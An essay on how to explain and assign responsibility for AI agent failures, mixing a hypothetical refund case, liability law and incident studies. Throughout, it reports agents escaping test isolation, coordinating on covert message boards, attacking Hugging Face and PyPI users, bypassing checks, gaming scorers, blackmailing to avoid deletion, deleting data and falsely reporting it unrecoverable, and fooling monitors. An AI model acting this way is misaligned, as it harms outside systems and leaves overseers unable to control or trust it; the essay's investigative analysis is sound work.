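The average gives a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Higher levels would call for closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested any system, so they report no findings. The only example they score is a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts. They give it about 3.0 and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

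An average can hide a low score on the dimension that matters most. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it can't anticipate any harm. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend choosing safeguards according to the separate scores. A larger limitation for an investigator is that the test measures a general capacity. Even a high score for the decision agent would not show whether it misread "5000" on this occasion or noticed the problem and went ahead.

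### What the agent's note changes

If the note is accurate, the missing unit is still a cause of the overpayment, since the agent would have had no reason to doubt a record that read "$50". But the agent knew enough to ask, so the explanation must also include the 30-second target and the priority the agent gave it.

This changes the remedy, because a currency field would have prevented this loss, but the decision agent could still notice that some other amount was odd and approve it anyway. The company could stop counting questions towards the time target and check whether the agent then asks them. If it still doesn't, the company may need a different model.

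Something similar has happened with a real model. Robert Wiblin, who presents a podcast about AI risk, describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to access GPT-3.5, an older model, through a particular account. The account had run out of credit. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scorer tested only the output. It then searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

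Porter and colleagues would still not blame the agent, because in their view it could not choose to act otherwise. The note matters more for judging people. If the company's logs had contained similar notes for weeks, the managers who set the target could have foreseen the overpayment. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, asks whose intentions an agent carries and holds its owner ultimately responsible. Here, the agent was carrying out the company's wish for speed. If it had instead misread the number, investigators would look first at whoever designed the record.

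### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

All this assumes that the note gives the agent's real reason. Anthropic made a similar assumption in July 2026, when it reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during several cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first reported that the models had attacked because they believed this, but concluded after further tests that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

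In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each piece of evidence from the incident on its own and judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went outside the exercise about 45% of the time in both cases. If its belief in a simulation had caused the action, weakening that belief should have made the action less common.

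The belief still had some effect. When the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that a host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Its behaviour seems to have depended on whether it had an excuse to carry on, which a reader would not expect from the reasoning.

Asking the agent afterwards is not much more reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question promised that the operators would not read the reply. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. Those models show that direct questions can fail, but not how often they fail with ordinary models.

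Persuasive reasoning can also mislead other AI systems. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that looked for sabotage and reckless behaviour missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, had the same problem with the AI models it used to analyse OpenAI's July 2026 incident. METR's chief scientist calls these models "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

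Anthropic's experiments also have limits. AI graders classified most of the answers. The replays began partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may have carried over from earlier steps. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

### Experiments on motive

Defenders of the view can reply that an investigator can use the note without believing it. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating harmful behaviour by AI models, treats written reasoning as a source of hypotheses, even though that reasoning is "not always faithful". Investigators then test each hypothesis by changing the agent's environment.

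*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an example in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had a simple programming task, but a check blocked it from submitting its work because of existing errors in the code. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check against its instructions instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often mentioned that fixing them would be a lot of work. It bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. To test whether the model tried to hide what it had done, the investigators let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, and it did not choose a narrower review after cheating. They concluded that the model was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove and went ahead anyway.

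The refund company could run similar tests. Even if the agent approved the claim to save time, it may have thought the company preferred speed. The table gives the result each of three explanations predicts.

| Test | The agent misread the amount | It thought the company preferred speed | It put the target above the company's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the time target | Approves | Asks about the unit | Asks about the unit |
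| Ask a fresh copy of the agent whether the amount looks odd | Sees no problem | Notices the problem | Notices the problem |
| Keep the target, but state that settling doubts comes first | Approves | Asks about the unit | Approves |

In practice the results would be rates rather than certainties, and several motives can fit the same behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a fairly harmless explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves, but they stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

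### METR's proposal for investigations

Outsiders can rarely run such tests, because they lack the model, the full trace and a copy of the environment. On July 28, 2026, METR published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones.

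The main questions would be what "motives" drove an agent's conduct and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators would ask, for example, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR asks for several kinds of access:

- **The models themselves.** Researchers would run every model involved in similar situations, which could show whether the conduct was a one-off or a disposition.
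- **Complete transcripts or environments.** These would allow researchers to reconstruct what happened.
- **Staff.** Interviews could fill in what the records omit.
- **Training data.** Automated searches could show how often the models had done something similar during training.

For a still deeper investigation, developers could remove parts of the training data to test whether they caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

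Companies have granted outside assessors different levels of access. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Claude incidents runs for at least eight weeks and covers employee interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's access would be narrower than it had proposed in October. Another assessor, Apollo Research, can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects. If a company chooses whom assessors interview, they will find it harder to learn whether its training or targets encouraged what the agent did.

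### The Replit deletion

Talk of an agent's motives can also distract from choices that people made. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a Fortune report about an entrepreneur who, in 2025, was using an AI coding agent from the software company Replit to build a prototype on a contacts database. He had set limits and written the main ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 user records. It then falsely told him that the lost data was unrecoverable.

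Huang's essay, published in June 2026, argues that people should ask at what level someone had authorised the agent to act, rather than conclude that it panicked and lied. The entrepreneur authorised a task, building a database. The agent chose the individual operations, each of which looked plausible, and the harm came from their combined outcome, which nobody had approved. A user could approve 47 operations in a row without seeing what they would do together.

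This explains the failure of oversight better than it explains everything the agent did. The entrepreneur had stated limits, and the level of authorisation doesn't explain why the agent gave a false answer about recovery. The agent may have been hiding the damage or may not have known that recovery was possible. An investigator could check whether the agent had information about backups when it answered. But, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, incident reports based on public data leave out the agent's written reasoning, so readers of the news can't settle the question.

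Another of Huang's cases fits the argument better. A researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest what it would delete and take no action until she said so, but it deleted messages in bulk. Huang reports that the agent's memory system had dropped the instruction, although the deletions look like defiance. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects for similar reasons to headlines that call agents "rogue". He considers the label anthropomorphic and thinks it obscures the important issues.

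Small design choices can greatly change behavior that seems to come from a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites experiments in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. Removing an instruction that told the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. In a separate study, sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone.

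People who want intentions in the explanation can accept these results, because an agent's goals come partly from its design. Chiappetta and Mahari make this point themselves, arguing that developers can adjust an agent's memory, planning and freedom to use tools. The set-up is also only part of the explanation. When Anthropic simulated an exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Yet Anthropic also believes none of the original incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet.

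A company that can't establish an agent's motive can still choose a repair that works whichever of several motives the agent had. If the payment service required a second human approval for any refund over $1,000, it would hold back the $5,000 payment whether the decision agent had misread the amount or hurried. The motive would matter if the agent began to split large refunds into payments of $1,000. An agent that had only misread a number would have no reason to do that.

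## The view that people and firms answer for duties set in advance

A company can decide who will answer for a failure before it happens. Before the refund system handles its first claim, the company could write a rule that the head of refunds answers for every payment over $1,000. Under that rule, the head of refunds would answer for the loss from the $5,000 payment whether the decisive error was the missing unit or the supervisor's approval, and whether the decision agent misread the amount or hurried.

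Investigators often can't determine why a failure happened. Experts disagree about which step caused it, and an agent's written reasoning may not give its real motive. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the usual way of finding fault assumes human agents, sequential decisions and traceable causes. AI agents don't fit any of these assumptions. A duty assigned to a person or firm in advance depends much less on these assumptions.

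Advance duties can also put the cost of a failure on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, a principle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the earlier example, a unit field would cut overpayments from 20 to 2 per 10,000 claims. Each overpayment costs $4,950, so the field would save $89,100 over 10,000 claims, which the supervisor handles in 25 working days. If the head of refunds answers for that sum, they have a strong reason to add the field. Making the supervisor answer for it wouldn't have the same effect, because the supervisor can't change the record and can only work more slowly and miss the quota.

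If nobody assigns the duty, people tend to assign it afterwards to whichever human was involved. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research on harmful mistakes for which responsibility was shared and unclear. Participants held a person more responsible when their partner was an AI than when it was another human, even when judging themselves.

A duty of this kind determines who answers for a failure but doesn't explain why it happened. The head of refunds would still have to find the missing unit or keep paying for the failures it causes.

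### Finding the duties

A company can't assign a duty that it has overlooked. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, offer a method for finding them, based on Porter and colleagues' formula for responsibility. The result is a diagram of actors, the things they do or decide, and the resources they produce, such as a warning or a dataset. Lines between them show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses which resource, who is subordinate to whom, and who acts in another's place. A team of experts builds it in five steps:

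1. List the people, institutions and AI systems that develop or operate the system.
2. List what they do and produce during operation, including their legal duties.
3. Work back to development and add the roles and resources on which operation depends.
4. State the kind of responsibility in each relationship.
5. Arrange everything in a diagram.

The team then tests each task against a set of guidewords, as engineers do to find hazards in industrial plants. The team asks whether the task could be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, badly timed or otherwise incorrect, what harm would follow, and who could prevent it.

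In the refund example, suppose that one firm supplied the intake agent, another supplied the decision and checking agents, and the company connected them. An analysis done before launch might include these entries.

| Task | Holder | Guideword | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the format of the record | Nobody | Missing | Each supplier follows its own convention | Give the task to the head of operations |
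| Record the amount | Intake agent | Insufficient | The record has no place for a unit | Head of operations adds a currency field |
| Check the decision | Checking agent | Insufficient | It sees only the record that the decision agent used | Head of operations supplies the customer's message |
| Give final approval | Supervisor | Overloaded | 72 seconds for each case | Management lowers the quota or sorts cases by size |
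| Answer for wrong payments | Supervisor | Misassigned | The supervisor controls neither the quota nor the record | Move the duty to the head of refunds |

With this method, the team could find all five problems from the design, before any agent had made a mistake. It could also find four of them with CAST, but this method puts a name beside each task as well.

The same diagram can record what went wrong. Ryan and colleagues drew one for the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. To show the failure, they changed "warning of collision" to "(late) warning of collision" and changed the driving system's link to it from a task to a cause. They held Uber's self-driving division morally responsible for its weak safety culture, but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis, because pressure to deliver may have made that failure involuntary.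 This distinction is debatable, since much of the pressure presumably came from the division's own managers. Ryan and colleagues accept that such judgments may be highly subjective and that the method still needs criteria for them.

Their other example is software they are developing to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications within six months. A clinician then decides what to do. The analysis showed that somebody needed to check the software tools for bugs, and that no organisation had yet established good practice for developing this kind of medical AI. It also showed that the clinician would do most of the work of catching wrong predictions, by talking to the patient, studying the software's explanation and relying on their own expertise.

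Ryan and colleagues recognise that this could lengthen consultations and leave the clinician with more risk. They worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for outputs they did not create. The method can therefore add to the burden it is supposed to reduce, though it does show where that burden came from. Experts have reviewed the two models, but nobody has yet checked such a model against a later accident to see whether it had identified the relevant duties.

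### Duties under the EU AI Act

Companies can't decide alone what they owe outsiders. Four laws set such duties, and differ most in how much an injured person has to prove.

| Law | Who answers | For what | What a claimant must prove | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 25 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Making human oversight possible and carrying it out | These articles give no right to compensation | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
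| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Any harm that existing law covers | The usual elements of the claim, such as negligence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components, and sometimes importers or sellers | Injury, and damage to private property or data | Defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
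| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company for how the car drives, and an insurer for compensation | Unsafe or unlawful driving, and accidents | The car caused the accident while driving itself, and damage resulted | Passed, with full operation planned for late 2027 |

Deciding on a shop refund is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but deciding whether a person is creditworthy is. Suppose a bank used the same arrangement of agents and one supervisor to decide on loans, and a missing unit led the bank to refuse someone a loan.

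Article 14 applies to the provider, the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 applies to the bank as deployer. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The supervisor gains powers under these articles but faces no penalty. The Act sets no minimum time per case, but if a regulator decided that 72 seconds was too little support, the bank would be in breach.

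Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A bank that used a general AI office assistant to assess borrowers would therefore become a provider.

The person who was refused the loan can complain to a regulator, which can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To get compensation, they would have to sue under other laws, and if their claim was based on fault, they would normally have to prove the fault and that it caused their loss. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier but, as Medsker and Virmani note, withdrew it.

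The duties in these three articles don't yet apply because the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

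### What an injured person must prove

Of the three laws that deal with compensation, California's AB 316 helps the claimant least. It adds one section to the California Civil Code, 1714.46, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The claimant must still have a case under existing law. For example, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis of the bill.

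Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays an example from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, but the instructions contained a mistake. In less than six hours, over 18,000 people received emails wrongly announcing a refund or a cancelled order. If a customer sued in California, the retailer couldn't use the defence that the AI had acted by itself. It could still argue that the messages didn't cause the customer's loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the AI's supplier was partly at fault. Courts may struggle to separate the banned defence from the permitted argument about foresight, since "nobody could have predicted what the AI would do" is close to both.

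The revised EU Product Liability Directive goes further by not requiring the claimant to prove that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The refund company could not use it, since only individuals can claim and purely financial losses don't count. If a missing unit in a pharmacy's software led to a patient receiving a hundred times the right dose, the patient could claim, but would have to prove that the software was defective, that they were injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A court would presume that the software was defective if the maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered, if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

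Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for complex cases greatly helps someone who can't inspect an AI agent, although judges have a lot of discretion over what counts as "likely" and "excessively difficult".

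The directive covers products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. EU countries must write the directive into national law by that same date. If a country is late, a claimant there may have trouble relying on the new rules against a private company, because a directive doesn't bind private parties directly.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to the pure form of this view. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and a named company must then answer for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat commits no offence because of how the car drives. They must still take over when the car gives a proper warning, and they remain responsible for things like insurance. If the car speeds, regulators can fine the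 company or suspend the authorisation.

For compensation, the Act relies on a 2018 law that makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. A cyclist hit by the car doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was liable. The Act also depends on someone deciding in advance that the car needs no supervision, so drivers of cars with ordinary driver assistance keep their existing responsibility. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it aimed to put the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027.

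### Who answers inside a company

Laws like these mostly place duties on the company and let it decide which manager or team holds them. Managers asked about this in 2026 gave very different answers.

The question was part of a yearly survey by the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective, published on 13 October in Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) puts the sample at 1,416 leaders and employees of large American organisations. More than 1,000 were leaders, from managers to owners, according to Entrepreneur, which gives rounded results for who should answer when an agent makes a serious mistake:

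- about a quarter named the employee using the agent
- about a quarter named that employee's manager
- a similar share named the company's risk team
- around 10% named the AI vendor
- around 10% were unsure

This doesn't prove that colleagues disagree with one another, since the respondents' companies could each have had a clear but different rule. The experience of Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, makes that less likely. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, he has found that senior executives, when asked who is accountable, most often reply that they have never thought about it.

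The same article reports that 48% of the managers let AI do work subject to human approval, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with some monitoring. An employee is therefore usually close to the mistake, which may be why so many managers named one.

Workers seem even less certain. Startups Magazine describes a survey by the software company Asana in which 39% of respondents said that nobody was responsible when an agent failed or that they didn't know who was.

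### Several suppliers

Duties are easiest to write in advance when one firm controls the system. In the refund example, the intake agent's manual might state that it records amounts in cents, while the decision agent's manual states that it reads them in dollars. Both agents would then have worked as documented, and unless a contract covered the conversion, each supplier could show that it did everything it promised.

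Real supply chains are longer than this. Ryan and colleagues describe different organisations contributing things such as training data, open-source tools and cloud services to one AI system, and they consider it infeasible to document every decision that could affect safety. Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for situations where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible.

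A sensible reply is that whoever connects the components should answer for the connections. Only the refund company could have read both manuals. Jerry Caviston, who runs the data company Archive360, takes a similar position in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. He accepts that a vendor may share responsibility for a defect, but holds that a company can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor.

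The law can also spare the injured person from choosing between suppliers. Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker of the pharmacy's software and the maker of a defective component can each owe the patient the full amount, and they divide it between themselves later. Under California's less generous rule, defendants who share the fault can each owe all of the financial loss but only their own portion for pain and suffering. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

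Under these rules, the patient doesn't have to wait for the two software makers to settle which of them caused the overdose. The makers may still dispute that for years, and causal shares or a search for the faulty step might be useful to them then.

This view is harder to apply when nobody connected the components. Customers may soon have their own AI agents that file refund claims. If a customer's agent sent "5000" and the company's agent read it as dollars, no firm would have designed the combined system or signed a contract covering it. A default rule, for example that whoever acts on an ambiguous amount must confirm it, would be reasonable, but until an industry body, a court or a legislature chooses one, neither side has a duty set in advance.

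### Duties without the power to fulfil them

Companies can easily give a duty to someone who has no means of carrying it out. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at American organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Three in four believed that IT leaders would be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use, and other departments had installed about a third of agents without IT's supervision. Workato, which paid for the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents and benefits from these findings.

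If those expectations are right, the duty falls on people who can't prevent the harm, so it can't be justified by how easily they could prevent it. Supporters of the view reply that such a duty is badly assigned rather than wrong in principle. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware argues in ITPro that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She says an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they can actually make. She also recommends that every important AI process have a named owner who can change or suspend it. In the refund case, the owner would be the head of refunds rather than the supervisor.

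Formal authority may still not be enough. In a Boston University experiment described in Success magazine, 98% of managers in the control group requested an extra review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost. A head of refunds who can suspend payments but would lose a bonus for doing so might also hesitate. Evidence from cars with driving automation also raises doubt about whether a human supervisor can use such a power in time. A duty should therefore come with a budget and enough time, and a company can check both before anything goes wrong.

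### Candid reporting

People who expect to be punished for a mistake have a reason to hide it. In the Workato survey, more than a third of the IT leaders thought their organisation would try to handle a serious incident without disclosing it, and nearly a quarter thought they would be expected to resign or step aside after a serious public one. These predictions don't show that stricter duties would make companies more secretive. But the incentive exists, and secrecy would deprive investigators of the records that every other view depends on.

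Ryan and colleagues want to clarify responsibility partly to protect people from unfair blame. They favour a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear. An engineer who can show that they did their assigned task properly has less reason to hide an incident, but this doesn't protect someone who made a careless error.

Another reply is to separate the duty to pay from the treatment of the person who reports an error. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Reporting doesn't change the airline's liability to passengers.

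Some of the new laws also discourage firms from withholding information. Under the Product Liability Directive, if a maker withholds evidence after a court orders disclosure, its product is presumed defective. The Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for authorised companies to withhold certain safety information, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame or liability. These measures work best once an outsider knows that something has happened. A company's own staff are likely to know first, so the refund company might promise not to discipline a supervisor who promptly reports an honest mistake, while the head of refunds still answers for the money.

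## Whether the structure or the agents explain a failure: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking part in a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test off the internet and apart from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they wrote after spending six days at OpenAI's offices for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

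Explanations by structure and by disposition differ on whether other agents in the same arrangement would have attacked, and whether the same agents would have attacked in a different arrangement. The arrangement consists of the agents' tasks, tools, instructions and budgets, the channels between them, and the people who could stop them.

| Explanation | Same model, July arrangement | Same model, different arrangement | Other models, July arrangement |
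|---|---|---|---|
| The arrangement was enough | Attack | No attack | Attack |
| The model's disposition was enough | Attack | Attack | No attack |
| The attack needed both | Attack | No attack | No attack |

The attack provides evidence only for the first column, where all three explanations predict the same thing. Evidence for the other two columns has to come from comparisons.

### The test and the models

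The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent passes by using that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company uses such tests to measure what its models can do and to choose safeguards for them. It therefore runs the tests inside isolated virtual computers, with some safeguards switched off.

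The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so it provides little evidence of how often OpenAI's products attack outsiders. The agents had none of the standing instructions, cybersecurity filters or automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its commercial systems. Some were also allowed far more reasoning than any customer gets.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and work with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had reduced safeguards here.

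### What people and agents decided

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a service that let them download software packages. The main events listed below come from OpenAI's report and the outside investigation.

| Date in 2026 | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Set some training tasks that needed files the agents could not reach | Left notes for one another on Artifactory |
| Late May | An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access | Reached the internet |
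| 26–27 June | Responders to an alert advised that the test need not stop | Took administrator control of Artifactory |
| 4–6 July | Took Artifactory offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed |
| 7 July | Restarted the tests, with tens of thousands of agents | Began their tasks |
| 8–13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off on the last day | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and attacked |
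| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster |

The failure began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way around the restriction and left a file on Artifactory while doing so. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to write their own.

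Staff had at least two chances to recognise the danger before July. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the messages. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. If both statements are right, some people in the company had information that had not reached those who most needed it. Analysts using Leveson's accident model look for this kind of missing feedback. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

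The repair in early July also fixed only part of the problem. Staff closed the routes the agents had used, and rebuilding Artifactory happened to wipe the messages. But the next runs still combined impossible tasks, a shared service and long budgets. The first began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 16:00 the next day agents had started another message board.

OpenAI also detected the attack late. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to its own discovery of the attack until 19 July. OpenAI believes that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for.

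### Roles that nobody assigned

The agents on the message board had no hierarchy of a top-level agent and subagents. They had started as separate workers on separate tasks, and they took on roles as they went along. Early on, outsiders wondered which agent was in charge, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) includes the question of whether a "top-level agent" knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its values.

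The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had spent hours on an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which became a coordinator. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through its delegates.

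Some of those delegates became recruiters, who were to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' chances of passing. One agent hesitated, but appears to have gone ahead after being told, in effect, that its score was already lost and the results would "save hundreds".

A functional explanation fits this well. An agent working alone had no reason to run an experiment whose result it would never see, but the recruiters connected agents that had nothing to lose with agents that could use the result. The group could therefore learn things that no member could have learned on its own. The group also had rules for shared work. An agent could ask others to hold off or veto a plan, and one agent waited through an announced countdown before taking over another agent's job.

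But the agents often coordinated poorly. One announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote each other's work. The agents still got past safeguards at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and they altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators later read.

Agents other than the coordinator of the earlier work led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the attackers into "lanes". An investigator can describe each of these new positions from the trace, including its tasks and the information it received. But nobody could have assigned duties to the positions beforehand, because they did not exist when the test began.

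### Why the agents attacked

Most of the agents thought they needed to know more about the automated scorer. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to obtain the flag for any task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they came to believe that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how to fool the scorer.

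The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined the attack. An agent could give several reasons.

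- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it
- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other agents' attempts
- 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour
- 21 wanted to help other agents

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning doesn't always show its real motive. But the attack is hard to understand without the mistaken belief, because the agents already had the answers. The board also matters because agents used it to pass the belief to others who might never have read the paper.

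### How outsiders and OpenAI read the incident

Wijk and colleagues concentrate on what the agents did and thought. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and they found no agent that had concluded it was allowed. Some agents wondered whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

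That sentence could support either explanation. The impossible task and the other agents' behaviour are part of the structure. But an agent in that situation could equally have stopped, so the conclusion "we should continue" seems to come more from the agent's disposition.

OpenAI's account changed emphasis between July and August. Its first announcement, on 21 July, called the event a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). The August publications describe failures of both security and alignment, meaning that the controls were too weak and the models did not behave as OpenAI intended. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn a reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals.

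OpenAI attributes the misaligned behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Only persistence is a property of a model, so the label "misalignment" doesn't establish that the agents' dispositions, rather than the structure, explain the failure. OpenAI also calls the combination rare and unexpected, which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which agents built message boards in May and again in July, after the repair.

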